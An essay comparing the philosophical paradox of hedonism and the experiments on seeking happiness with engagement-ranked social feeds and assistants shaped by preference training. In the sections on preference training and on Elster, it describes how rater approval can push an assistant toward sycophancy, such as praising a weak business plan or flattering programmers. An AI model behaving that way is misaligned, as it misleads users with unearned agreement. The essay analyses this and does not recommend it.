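# The paradox of hedonism and engagement metrics: when optimising for user satisfaction undermines it

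## The paradox of hedonism, and what feeds and assistants are optimised for

The paradox of hedonism is the claim that people who make their own pleasure their direct or only aim tend to get less of it. For example, a guest who keeps checking whether a party is fun is distracted from the conversation and music that might have made it fun, and so enjoys the evening less than a friend who never checks. Philosophers call such an aim self-defeating because pursuing it leads people to achieve it less well.

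Critics make a similar-sounding complaint about social media feeds and AI assistants. They say the software ranks posts or composes answers to raise some measure of how users respond, and the measure goes up while users end up no better off, or worse off. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan imagines a TikTok user who swipes past a medical expert's reminder about flu shots and lingers on an angry video, enjoying it in the moment and regretting it later. TikTok's data includes the time spent on the video but not the later regret.

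The resemblance between these two cases may be only superficial. Philosophers have discussed the first kind for about three centuries and computer scientists the second for a couple of decades, but hardly anyone seems to have argued for the comparison at length.

### Butler, Mill and Sidgwick

The paradox of hedonism draws on an argument from 1726 by the English clergyman Joseph Butler. In the eleventh of his sermons preached at the Rolls Chapel in London (text at Project Canterbury), Butler distinguished self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular appetites and affections for external things, such as honour, power or the good of another person. He held that happiness consists in one of these appetites getting its object, so someone who desired only happiness would have nothing to be happy about. Butler was attacking the theory that all desire is really desire for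 pleasure, and the paradox was a side effect of his argument. Lorenzo Buscicchi's *Paradox of Hedonism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats Butler's argument as a harbinger of the paradox and perhaps its first full instance.

John Stuart Mill came to the idea through a breakdown. He had read the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham as a teenager and planned a life of social reform. In 1826, aged twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at once, and realised that he would not. Months of depression followed. In his *Autobiography*, Mill traced a lasting change in his opinions and character to this crisis. He still believed that happiness is the goal of life, but now thought that people reach it only "by not making it the direct end". In his view, happy people focus on something else, such as other people's happiness or an art they follow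 for its own sake, and find happiness along the way.

Mill's breakdown is slightly odd evidence for this lesson, because he had been aiming at reform, a goal well outside himself. He says he went wrong by staking all his own happiness on pursuing that one goal, which resembles the party guest's mistake only loosely, if at all.

The name comes from the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, that "the impulse towards pleasure, if too predominant, defeats its own aim". He could hardly see this effect in passive sensual pleasures, since a glutton who thinks constantly about the pleasure of eating still gets hungry and enjoys dinner. He saw it in active enjoyments. Someone who plays a game for excitement has to start wanting to win before it becomes exciting, and a scholar enjoys study fully only after becoming curious enough to forget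 themselves for a while. Sidgwick also thought Butler had overstated his case, since people can enjoy a smell they had no prior desire for.

Later in the book Sidgwick calls this the "Fundamental Paradox of Egoistic Hedonism", egoistic hedonism being the doctrine that each person should seek their own greatest pleasure. He calls the pursuit of pleasure "practically self-limiting" but denies that it is necessarily futile. He thought a sensible pleasure-seeker puts pleasure out of mind for a while, gets absorbed in something, and thinks about it again later. He didn't expect this to be hard, because people lose sight of their ends all the time and start treating the means as ends.

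The paradox is an empirical irony about how minds work. Wanting pleasure and getting it involves no logical contradiction, a point the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Peter Singer. The effect could therefore be strong for some pleasures and absent for others, and experiments can bear on it, though why it happens is disputed. Buscicchi prefers a fairly narrow version, in which only the *overly conscious* pursuit of pleasure is self-defeating. He sets aside weakness of will, where people act against their own better judgement. That exclusion matters for feeds because a good deal of regretted scrolling looks like weakness of will, as when someone keeps scrolling despite knowing a walk would be nicer, which isn't a case of pursuing pleasure too hard.

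### How a feed ranks posts

Most large feeds work in roughly the same way, and X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its code to show the steps. According to the documentation that X (2026) released in May, the system gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from everywhere else, and throws out duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A neural network then looks at what the user has liked, replied to and shared before, and estimates the probability that this user will take each of a range of actions on each remaining post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

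score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

It then lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, sorts the posts by score, and shows the top of the list.

The weights are where the company's choices enter. X added working values to the public code in August 2026, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), reported them:

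| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

X's developers added a note the next day explaining that the weights multiply the probabilities that a particular viewer will take each action, not counts of other people's actions. This corrected some readers' conclusion that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to have a noticeable effect.

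Suppose, using made-up probabilities, that a user has a 10% chance of liking a pleasant post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of tapping "not interested". The formula gives the post a score of 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.043, or about 0.057. An irritating post with a 4% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of "not interested" scores 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.086, or about 0.084. The irritating post ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and twice as likely to tap "not interested".

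These numbers change over time. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the December 2026 code, Mick found values of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested".

Engineers usually decide whether to keep a change to the ranking by running an A/B test. They give the new version to a random subset of users and compare, say, the share who open the app each day with the share among everyone else. The test usually catches a change that annoys people within days, but often misses one that disappoints them slowly, because few companies will wait six months for a result and by then they have changed many other things. Narayanan mentions a longer test in which Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year.

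Among other platforms, YouTube predicts watch time, and Facebook has used a weighted mix of likes, reactions, comments and reshares. All of these count as engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts that recommender systems of the 1990s asked people to rate what they read, but most people wouldn't bother. Clicks take no extra effort from the user and can be recorded for every item, which is a large part of why designers came to use them instead.

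### How an assistant learns from approval

An assistant has no list of posts to sort. Its developers shape it through preference training, which means training a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people would choose one over the other:

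P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

They then adjust the assistant to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. Some variants skip the separate reward model or use an AI for some of the judging. After release, thumbs-up buttons and A/B tests can provide more judgements. A user's or rater's immediate judgement of an output is an approval signal.

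Preference training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model is initially equally likely to praise it or list its flaws. Raters prefer the praise 60% of the time, so by the formula above, praise scores about 0.41 higher. In the standard version of the method, training multiplies the odds of praise over criticism by e raised to the score gap divided by the penalty strength. With an illustrative but plausible penalty strength of 0.1, the odds of praise go from even to about 58 to 1. The model then lists the flaws less than 2% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred that answer.

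This is one route to sycophancy, in which an assistant pleases the user with unjustified agreement, praise or endorsement. Praising a good plan is not sycophancy, because the praise is deserved. The rater in the example also had no stake in the plan and judged the answer within a minute or so of reading it, while the user may need a year to find out whether the advice was good.

### Engagement, approval, satisfaction and wellbeing

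People often confuse engagement, approval, satisfaction and wellbeing, partly because "users love it" can mean any of them. If someone spends ninety minutes watching a video app one evening and taps "like" on three videos, the ninety minutes are engagement and the likes are approval. Satisfaction is the user's own judgement of the experience when asked, such as their answer to a survey the next morning about whether the evening was worth it. Wellbeing is how well their life goes over time, which researchers estimate with scales for mood, loneliness or life satisfaction. An evening can score well on engagement and approval but badly on satisfaction. It can also be satisfying but part of a month that leaves the person lonelier.

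A ranking system can take satisfaction into account. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were "worth your time", and YouTube has asked how satisfied they were with recommendations. According to Partnership on AI, engineers usually then train a model to predict the survey answers and add the prediction to the same weighted sum as clicks and likes. But the answers are scarce, because surveys tire people out, and the people who respond differ from those who don't. Wellbeing is even harder to use in ranking. One method that the engineering body IEEE advocates is to measure users' wellbeing before and after a product change and compare the difference with that of a control group of non-users. This can evaluate the product change, but it can't be used to choose which of two videos to show someone tonight.

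The quantities that are easier to measure therefore tend to serve as proxies, standing in for something harder to measure. Proxies are unavoidable and often fine, but people worry about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking its goal once it becomes the target. YouTube used to rank videos by how likely people were to click on them. Uploaders learned to make thumbnails, often sexualised ones, that drew clicks whatever the video was like, and in 2012 the company switched to watch time. X seems to be having a similar problem with replies. Its code now includes labels for posts that fish for them, and X says a labelled post gets no ranking credit for predicted replies, though Mick couldn't confirm that this part was live.

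Economists make a related distinction between revealed preference, what a person's choices suggest they want, and stated preference, what they say they want when asked. Engagement ranking relies on revealed preference, which can differ a lot from stated preference. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared the answers with their feeds. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the For You feed than posts that matched them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), when users configured a feed around values they chose, its order was uncorrelated with the order of their engagement feed. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*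 (2026) distinguished content that gets engagement from content an ideal feed should put first. These findings don't show that stated preferences are the true ones, because people asked about an ideal feed may describe the person they would like to be, or what they think others should see.

Psychologists and neuroscientists also distinguish wanting, the drive to seek something, from liking, the pleasure it gives. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, as when someone keeps reaching for a phone they no longer enjoy. A click is fairly direct evidence of wanting but much weaker evidence of liking.

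### What went wrong, if anything did

Narayanan reports an episode at Facebook that shows why people disagree about cases like these. In early 2021, the company used user surveys to train a model to identify posts people considered "bad for the world", and showed those posts to fewer people. The first version suppressed objectionable content, but people also opened the app less often. Facebook then deployed a weaker version.

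When a measure of satisfaction rises and the user does worse, there are three possible explanations. The first is that the wrong thing was measured. One could say this of Facebook, because opening the app was never a good stand-in for being glad one had. The second is that Facebook may have measured exactly what it cared about and got it, in which case the aim that succeeded wasn't the user's. The third is the paradox of hedonism, in which satisfaction itself is the aim and pursuing it undermines it. This could happen if satisfaction is what the philosopher Jon Elster calls a by-product state, one that comes from doing other things and is hard to produce on purpose.

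## Why aiming at pleasure might reduce it: four explanations and the experiments

If aiming at pleasure does reduce it, the remedy depends on the reason. Someone who gets little pleasure because they choose the wrong things needs better information. But if they spoil their pleasures by checking on them, they need to check less, and more information might make things worse.

Alexander Dietz's *Explaining the Paradox of Hedonism* (2018) describes the two explanations that philosophers mostly discuss. One is that people are bad at predicting what they will enjoy. The other is that anyone who wants only pleasure cannot experience some of the greatest pleasures. Dietz then develops a third explanation from Butler's sermon. Psychologists have mostly tested a fourth, that attending to one's own pleasure spoils it.

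### Predicting feelings badly

According to what Dietz calls the incompetence account, people who aim at pleasure miss it because they misjudge how things will make them feel. He takes the account from the philosopher Ben Eggleston, whose examples are that people overestimate how happy income will make them and underestimate the harm of long commutes. The philosopher Dan Haybron has collected evidence of such errors. People often imagine how an event will feel when it happens and assume the feeling will last, but it usually fades much sooner. For example, someone who takes a better-paid job an hour away might get used to the salary within a year but still hate the train journey.

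Thinking harder doesn't reliably help. In *The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating*, the draft of a chapter published in 2003, Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein describe an experiment in which people chose an art poster to take home. Two weeks later, those who had first analysed why they felt as they did about each poster were less satisfied with their choice than those who had simply picked one, and less likely to have hung it up. In a similar study of strawberry jams, people's ratings correlated at 0.56 with those of expert tasters if they just tasted the jams, but at only 0.16 if they listed their reasons first. Schooler and his co-authors think people who search for reasons give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words.

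Bad prediction alone doesn't produce the paradox, though. People must also get more pleasure when they aim at something else, which depends on what that is. Schooler and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Tim Kasser and Richard Ryan, who found that people with wealth as a central goal felt worse from day to day than people who cared more about relationships, personal growth or improving the world. The goals might not be the cause, since people with troubled childhoods are also more likely to make wealth a central goal. But if they are, replacing pleasure with another aim won't always help.

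### Pleasures closed to the pleasure-seeker

The special-goods account comes from a 1976 paper by the philosopher Michael Stocker, which Dietz quotes. Stocker counted "love, friendship, affection, fellow feeling, and community" among the greatest sources of personal pleasure. He argued that people who do everything for their own pleasure can't have these things, because being a friend involves doing some things for the friend's sake. Someone who visits a sick friend in hospital only to enjoy feeling kind has no reason to stay once the visit gets dull, and the friend would be hurt to find out why they came.

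A hedonist might reply using the distinction between basic and non-basic desires that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* draws. A desire is basic if a person has it regardless of what else they think satisfying it will bring about. The hedonist could say that they do want their friend to be well, but that this desire is non-basic because they have it in the expectation of pleasure. Stocker would presumably answer that wanting a friend to be well for this reason is what is wrong with the hospital visitor.

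Buscicchi, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks the special-goods account reduces to the incompetence account. He argues that hedonists who knew what leads to pleasure would cultivate friendships as a means to it, so those who don't are making a mistake. This seems hasty, because Stocker's hedonist may know that friendship is the most pleasant thing available and still be unable to get it by wanting it as a means.

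Buscicchi's argument works better with Sidgwick's psychological claim that people can usually become interested in any end by putting effort into it. A lonely person might join a choir to feel better and, two months later, be worried about whether the altos are ready for the concert. A competent hedonist could get the special goods this way, but they would have to do some things for reasons other than pleasure, which is roughly what Stocker claimed.

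In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Iris Mauss and colleagues showed 43 women a 35-minute film clip about intimacy and relationships. Some had first read a news piece about the benefits of happiness, and the others a neutral article. Those who had read about happiness reported significantly more loneliness after the film. The researchers suspected that Western ideas of happiness are so personal that people who pursue it neglect their ties to others. This fits the special-goods account, but the sample was very small, and feeling lonely after a film is very different from losing a friend.

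### Dietz's version of Butler's argument

On both accounts so far, the paradox is an accident of human psychology. Butler thought it had to do with the nature of pleasure itself, and Dietz tries to find a version of Butler's idea that works.

On the simplest version, pleasure is the satisfaction of desires for things other than pleasure. But people also take pleasure in pleasure. In one of Buscicchi's examples, someone feels content about being relaxed. Pleasure doesn't require the satisfaction of any desire at all, because false beliefs can please people. Al Gore may have been briefly happy in 2000 because he believed he had won the presidential election.

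Dietz therefore makes pleasure depend on belief, adapting a condition from the philosopher Chris Heathwood. A person is pleased at a given time only if, and because, they want something for its own sake at that time and believe it to be the case.

His other premise is that a rational person believes something only if they think they have evidence that it is true whether or not they believe it. Suppose a benevolent spirit ensures that whichever horse you believe will win the race does win. Any belief you formed about the winner would be true, but you would have no evidence for picking one horse over another, so on this view it would be irrational to believe that any particular horse will win.

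Now take someone who is rational, understands their own mind, and has never wanted anything for its own sake except their own pleasure. The argument runs as follows:

1. To be pleased, they must believe that something they want is the case. They want only their own pleasure, so they must believe that they have been pleased, are pleased or will be pleased.
2. If they have never yet been pleased, and know this, the belief has to be about the present or the future.
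3. They know that they will be pleased only if they come to believe it. So they can have no evidence for the belief that doesn't depend on their holding it.
4. A rational person doesn't form a belief like that. So they never form it, and are never pleased.

Relying on a later pleasure doesn't help. If a hedonist expects to be pleased tomorrow, tomorrow's pleasure will need a belief of its own, and if that belief is about the day after, the same problem recurs. This can't go on forever, because they will eventually die. The pleasures of two days can't support each other either, with Monday's resting on the prospect of Tuesday's and Tuesday's on the memory of Monday's. On Monday, they would know that Tuesday's pleasure will be real only if they already believe in it.

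The argument has the same structure as a puzzle by the philosopher Peter Cave. A sick woman called Miranda takes a placebo, which will cure her only if she believes she will get better. If she thinks the pill contains a working drug, she seems to have good evidence that she will get better, so she believes it and recovers. If she learns that the pill is a placebo and that her recovery depends on her own belief, she no longer has that evidence, so she stops believing she will get better and is not cured.

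The hedonist can also escape through a mistaken belief, such as expecting to enjoy travelling because other people do. A better way out is to want something besides pleasure. Someone who wants to run for its own sake can start running and be pleased to see that they are doing so. Their evidence isn't circular, because they can see that they are running whether or not they are pleased.

This conclusion is extreme, since it implies that a perfectly rational and well-informed lifelong hedonist gets no pleasure. Dietz doesn't find this absurd, but he expects that some readers will, so he offers them a weaker version. In it, people get much of their pleasure from believing that they have what they want, and mostly believe only what they take to be independently true. Like the other accounts, this version is a claim about human psychology. Dietz also extends the strict argument to people who desire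 only each other's pleasure.

Buscicchi has two main objections. One is that an argument about ideal agents has little practical use, because people aren't ideal. The other is that its theory of pleasure is wrong. He points out that people enjoy pleasant surprises they had no prior desire for, and he cites neuroscientific evidence that pleasure isn't reducible to desire.

The point about surprises is fairly weak, because Dietz's condition requires only that the desire and the belief exist at the same time, and someone who walks into their own surprise party may start wanting it as soon as they see it. The neuroscience could be a stronger objection. If people can like something without wanting it, pleasure doesn't require desire. But neuroscientists usually use "wanting" to mean a drive to go and get something, which may not be what Dietz means by desire.

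Hardly anyone resembles Dietz's hedonist, which further limits the argument. A glutton who wants the taste of roast chicken for its own sake wants something other than pleasure, and can be pleased in the ordinary way. The same is true of anyone who wants warmth or music. The argument therefore does little to explain why ordinary people who try too hard to enjoy a party have a worse time.

Dietz's argument may work better as an objection to the theory Butler was attacking, that all desire is desire for one's own pleasure. If that theory were true, everyone would be in this hedonist's position to the extent that they were rational and well informed. But people who know themselves well don't seem to lack pleasure, so anyone who accepts Dietz's premises has a reason to reject the theory.

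### Checking on pleasure

Mill wrote in his *Autobiography*, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." On this account, the party guest loses the pleasure by examining it, even if they picked the right party and want many things besides pleasure.

Sidgwick thought that the desire for pleasure and the desires that lead to pleasure are hard to feel at the same time, so someone too preoccupied with their own happiness loses the interest in other things that happiness depends on.

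Schooler and colleagues suggest that checking might do harm by drawing attention away from the activity, so that people miss its subtler good points, and by inviting comparison with how good the evening could have been. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi found that people absorbed in a difficult task don't think about whether they are happy, but afterwards describe that absorption as one of the best states they know. In another experiment, people who scrutinised their amusement at cartoons found the cartoons less funny. Schooler and colleagues also suggest that someone who goes to a concert to become happier may enjoy the music less because they have made it a means to an end, much as people can lose interest in a hobby once someone pays them to do it.

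This account combines two ideas that experiments can partly separate. The first is that checking how happy you are may itself be a distraction. The second is that checking may be harmless unless people decide they are less happy than they should be and are disappointed. If the harm comes from disappointment, someone with modest expectations could check as often as they liked without harm.

### Stravinsky, New Year's Eve and a gold medal

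Schooler and colleagues ran one of the first direct tests. They played people Stravinsky's *Rite of Spring*, chosen because its complexity and discord make it hard to tell whether one is enjoying it. Some participants simply listened, some tried to make themselves as happy as possible, and some continuously moved a slider to show how happy they were. A fourth group tried to be happy while using the slider. Everyone reported their happiness and mood before and after, and adjusted a drawing of a face between a frown and a smile.

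People who monitored their happiness reported smaller gains than people who didn't, both on the numerical scale and with the face. Trying to be happy mainly lowered people's ratings of their mood. The draft gives no sample size, and Schooler and colleagues call the results preliminary. They also point out that the monitors may have enjoyed the music as much as the others but judged their feelings more accurately. People who only listened may have assumed afterwards that the music must have made them happier.

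The same researchers asked 475 people about their plans for New Year's Eve 1999, and later asked them how it had gone. Of these, 83% enjoyed it less than they had expected. Enjoyment fell short of expectations by 2.43 points on a ten-point scale for people who had planned a big party, 1.57 for those who had planned a small celebration, and 0.9 for those who had planned none.

Most of this effect is probably not the paradox. The researchers measured enjoyment relative to expectation, so people who expected a lot were more easily disappointed. With planned time and spending held constant, each extra point of expected enjoyment lowered the difference between actual and expected enjoyment by 0.82 points. If that is an ordinary regression coefficient, actual enjoyment rose by about 0.18 points for each point of expectation, so people who expected more enjoyed the evening slightly more but were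 also more disappointed. The result for time is better evidence of the paradox, because among people with similar expectations and budgets, those who planned to spend longer on preparations enjoyed the night less.

Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011), in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?*, worried that participants in the Stravinsky experiment could guess what the researchers hoped to find, so they told 70 young women that the new study was about television programming. Some of the women read a fake newspaper article saying that happier people are more successful, healthier and more popular. The others read the same text with "making accurate judgments" in place of happiness. Each woman then watched a two-minute film of either a figure skater winning a gold medal and celebrating with her coach, or a man suddenly losing his wife after a happy evening out dancing.

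Among the 35 women who saw the skater, those who had read about happiness reported a lower ratio of positive to negative emotion, by about 0.8 standard deviations. They also scored lower on an indirect measure of mood, how much they liked two abstract polygons. Among the women who saw the sad film, the article made no significant difference.

Mauss and colleagues think disappointment was responsible. The women who saw the skater after reading about happiness rated their disappointment with their own feelings at 3.1 out of 9, against 1.7 in the comparison group, and this difference statistically accounted for the difference in reported emotion. The article led women to try harder to feel good during both films, but only those who saw the skater felt worse. The researchers conclude that neither trying to be happy nor being aware of one's happiness causes the harm by itself.

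That last inference isn't very secure. A film about a sudden death offers little enjoyment to spoil, so distraction would also have had less effect there. Disappointment also failed to account for the polygon ratings, which Mauss and colleagues suggest self-monitoring might explain. Buscicchi cites both this experiment and the Stravinsky one to support his view that *overly conscious* pursuit is the problem, but Mauss's participants had only read that happiness was good for them, and nobody told them to pursue or monitor anything.

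The effect is probably also smaller than it looks. In a comparison of 35 people, only a gap of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more is statistically significant, so any significant result from a study this size will look large. Psychologists have also become warier of studies with no analysis plan publicly registered in advance. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist quoted in Freethink's *Scientists scrutinize happiness research*, compares the older practice to shooting arrows at a wall and drawing the bullseye afterwards. No direct replication of the skating experiment seems to have been published.

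### Wanting happiness and worrying about it

Most later studies have used a questionnaire that Mauss and colleagues wrote for the same paper. It has seven statements, such as "Feeling happy is extremely important to me" and "If I don't feel happy, maybe there is something wrong with me". In their sample of 59 women in Denver, those who agreed more strongly with these statements were less happy, but only if their lives had been relatively free of stress.

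Later results are mixed. Hansenne (2021), in *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, surveyed 683 people and again found that those who valued happiness more had lower wellbeing. In *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness*, a study of Spanish women, valuing happiness was associated with more negative emotion but had no significant link to the other two measures of wellbeing.

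The paradox isn't universal, and in East Asia the relationship can reverse. *Do people who highly value happiness tend to ruminate?* recounts research by the psychologist Brett Ford and colleagues, who found that valuing happiness went with lower wellbeing among American students but higher wellbeing among students in Japan and Taiwan. They suggest that East Asian students think happiness comes from being with others, so those who value it spend more time with people. If so, this somewhat supports the special-goods account, since people who pursue happiness through other people seem to do fine.

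Zerwas, Ford and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness*, argue that the questionnaire had mixed up two traits, aspiring to happiness (regarding it as a very important goal) and concern about happiness (judging whether one is happy enough). In each of their five samples, which totalled 1,815 people, the answers fitted two related traits better than one. The researchers dropped one statement from the questionnaire and added two about concern, including "If I don't feel happy, I worry about it".

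They then compared the two traits with a combined measure of life satisfaction, psychological wellbeing and freedom from depressive symptoms, in three of the samples:

| Trait | Correlation with wellbeing at the same time | Correlation with wellbeing six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about happiness | −0.44 | −0.45 |
| Aspiring to happiness | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The later measurements come from two of these three samples.

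Zerwas and colleagues also tested why concern might do harm. For eight days, women in the San Francisco Bay Area described the best event of each day and how they felt about their reaction to it. Women who were more concerned about happiness tended to be more disappointed in their feelings during these good moments, and women who were more disappointed had lower wellbeing six months after the study began. This held when the researchers accounted for how intense the events were and how much the women worried in general.

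These results favour the disappointment explanation over the distraction one. They also fit poorly with some of the philosophical explanations. One of the four statements used to measure aspiring to happiness says that things matter to the respondent only insofar as they affect their own happiness. That is close to a definition of the egoistic hedonist, and Stocker's and Dietz's accounts both imply that such a person will be badly off. Yet people who scored high on aspiring were, on average, about as well off as anyone else. Still, agreeing with a statement on a questionnaire isn't the same as living by it, and the other three statements are less extreme.

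The study can't show that concern causes unhappiness. The researchers didn't manipulate either trait or try to predict *changes* in wellbeing, so people who are already unhappy may worry about being unhappy. The statements about concern also sound a bit like symptoms of distress, although most of the links remained significant after the researchers controlled for a general tendency to worry. The skating experiment can't show that concern causes unhappiness either, because its fake article could have raised aspiration, concern or both. In a pilot study, the article raised people's scores on the older questionnaire, which mixes the two traits.

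Other people may also influence how happy someone thinks they should be. In *Perceiving societal pressure to be happy is linked to poor well-being*, a survey of 7,443 people in 40 countries, those who felt society expected them to be happy tended to have worse wellbeing, particularly in happier countries. This is also a correlation, and unhappy people may notice the pressure more.

### Self-defeating or self-limiting

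In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit distinguished two ways a theory about what to aim at can be self-defeating. A theory is *indirectly* self-defeating if people who try to achieve its aims achieve them less well as a result. It is *directly* self-defeating if people achieve its aims less well even when they successfully follow it.

The party guest is a case of indirect self-defeat, because the trying itself reduces the pleasure. Direct self-defeat can't easily happen to one person alone, since someone who succeeds in doing whatever brings them the most pleasure has got the most pleasure available. It happens more easily in a group. If everyone at a concert stands up to see better, each person may be doing the best they can given what the others are doing, but they all end up less comfortable with the same view as before.

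Buscicchi classes overly conscious pursuit as indirect self-defeat and incompetence as direct. The label "direct" fits incompetence badly, because someone who takes the wrong job hoping to be happy hasn't successfully done what hedonism recommends. Buscicchi also notes that Parfit excluded harm caused by people's mistakes, because the person is then at fault, not the theory.

Philosophers mostly agree that a theory of what is good for a person can be right even if aiming at that good is self-defeating. Someone can hold that pleasure is the only thing that makes life go well and also that it is best not to think about pleasure often. Dietz's argument is harder to set aside in this way, because if the paradox arises from people being rational and knowing themselves, a hedonist can't blame it on human weakness. Dietz claims only that hedonists would need a different reply, not that this refutes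 hedonism.

Sidgwick's view that the pursuit of pleasure is self-limiting but not futile holds up fairly well against the experiments. He thought people should keep the aim but think about it less often, which is roughly the right advice if the harm comes from worrying about happiness rather than aspiring to it. Schooler and colleagues similarly compare the pursuit of happiness to flying a plane mostly on autopilot, with the pilot taking the controls now and then, because people who never check may not notice what makes them happy.

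Sidgwick also considered a person much like Dietz's hedonist, who starts out caring only about their own pleasure. He thought even this person could escape the paradox by becoming convinced that they had to want other things, then throwing themselves into some activity until they came to care about it. Dietz rules this out only by stipulating that the person remains a hedonist for life. Sidgwick added that nobody starts out this way, because everyone already has other desires by the time they begin to plan their life.

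Some people say that love or religious devotion at its best requires complete self-sacrifice. Sidgwick didn't think anyone could both seek their own happiness above all and be truly willing to give it up, so he admitted that a rational egoist would miss the special pleasure of giving oneself up entirely. He thought this pleasure too rare for most people to count it as part of happiness.

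## The view that satisfaction cannot be aimed at directly, by a person or a system

A party guest who keeps checking whether they are having fun spoils only their own evening. Companies build feeds and assistants to satisfy other people, so the paradox applies to these systems only if trying to please someone else can also backfire. Sometimes it does, as when a host asks every ten minutes whether everyone is having a good time, and the guests start to feel watched and say yes to be polite.

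On one view, engagement optimisation fails for the same reason as this host. Satisfaction comes from other things, and neither a person nor a system can achieve it by aiming at it directly. Elster and Dietz provide much of what a defence of this view would need.

### Elster on by-products

In *States that are essentially by-products*, a chapter of *Sour Grapes* (1983, online edition 2016), Elster discusses states that can come about only as by-products of actions people take for other ends. Spontaneity is one example, because someone who sets out to be spontaneous at dinner has to plan it and watch how it is going, and so isn't being spontaneous. Most by-products can also be achieved on purpose, such as the fitness people gain from walking to work.

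Elster thinks people make two mistakes about these states. They try to bring them about, and when they see one, they assume somebody produced it deliberately. He wasn't writing about AI, but a software company could make both mistakes. Suppose surveys show that programmers love a coding assistant because its code runs. Its developers might think programmers love it because it was trained on thumbs-ups. If they then give thumbs-ups more weight, the assistant may flatter users more without writing better code.

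The chapter also covers attempts to produce such states in other people. Ordering someone to be spontaneous doesn't work, and Elster argues that behaviour designed to impress tends to fail. An audience may admire a pianist who seems absorbed in the music, then admire her less on noticing that she added the fast passages to show off. He thinks artists are constantly tempted to impress people, and that art made for that purpose rarely succeeds.

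Many satisfactions don't fit this pattern, though. A comedian spends years working out how to make people laugh, and audiences laugh even though they know this. Diners don't enjoy a meal less because the chef cooked it to please them. Much of what people get from a feed is amusement, so Elster's idea fits feeds rather badly. It fits better when people want admiration, trust or an honest opinion, which they often ask assistants for.

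### Two people who want only each other's pleasure

Dietz argued that a rational, well-informed person who has only ever wanted their own pleasure can't get any. He extends this to two people, perhaps madly in love, who each want nothing for its own sake except the other's pleasure. Call them Ana and Ben. On his theory, people are pleased only if they believe that something they want is the case, so the argument goes like this:

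1. Ana will be pleased only if she believes that Ben is pleased at some point.
2. Ben will be pleased only if he believes that Ana is pleased at some point. Since he is well informed, he will believe this only if it is true.
3. So Ben will be pleased only if Ana is, and Ana will be pleased only if she believes that Ben will be.
4. Ana can see that her belief about Ben would be true only if she held it. A rational person doesn't form a belief like that, so she never forms it, and neither of them is ever pleased.

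Real couples come close to this when each insists on going to whichever restaurant the other would like. They can choose once one of them admits to wanting a particular kind of food.

Dietz (2021), in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, treats such cases as examples of a more general paradox of desire satisfaction. If everything you want involves getting what you want, you won't get it. A genie can't help you if your only wish is that your wishes come true. This version doesn't depend on any theory of pleasure, so it avoids the main objections to Dietz's earlier argument.

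The problem can also arise, less obviously, on a theory of wellbeing on which it is good for people to have things such as friends while also wanting them for their own sake. Dietz considers someone who accepts this theory and so wants only this combination. This person wants friends only as part of the combination, not for their own sake, and so never achieves it.

Dietz doesn't apply this argument to software, but one could try applying it to an assistant trained solely to give answers that please the user. If the user wants a spreadsheet to add up correctly, the assistant can please them by fixing the formula, so there is no circularity. The argument applies only if the user wants nothing except to be pleased, because then no answer would give them what they want.

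Hardly any user wants only to be pleased, so the argument, taken strictly, applies to almost nobody. Even someone who says they just want to be entertained finds some jokes funnier than others. But the argument does show that a system for pleasing people depends on their wanting other things, and such a system could undermine itself by weakening those wants.

The philosopher Anthony Cross raises a similar concern about streaming services in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism*. He argues that people who rely too heavily on recommendations from the likes of Netflix and Spotify explore less, have less autonomy in their tastes, and end up less satisfied with what they watch and hear. He blames this largely on companies optimising their recommenders to captivate users. The recommendations are attractive and effortless at first, but they gradually reshape people's tastes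 in ways that tie them to the platform. Someone who used to seek out obscure Iranian films might come to watch whatever starts next, and have fewer strong preferences for a recommender to satisfy.

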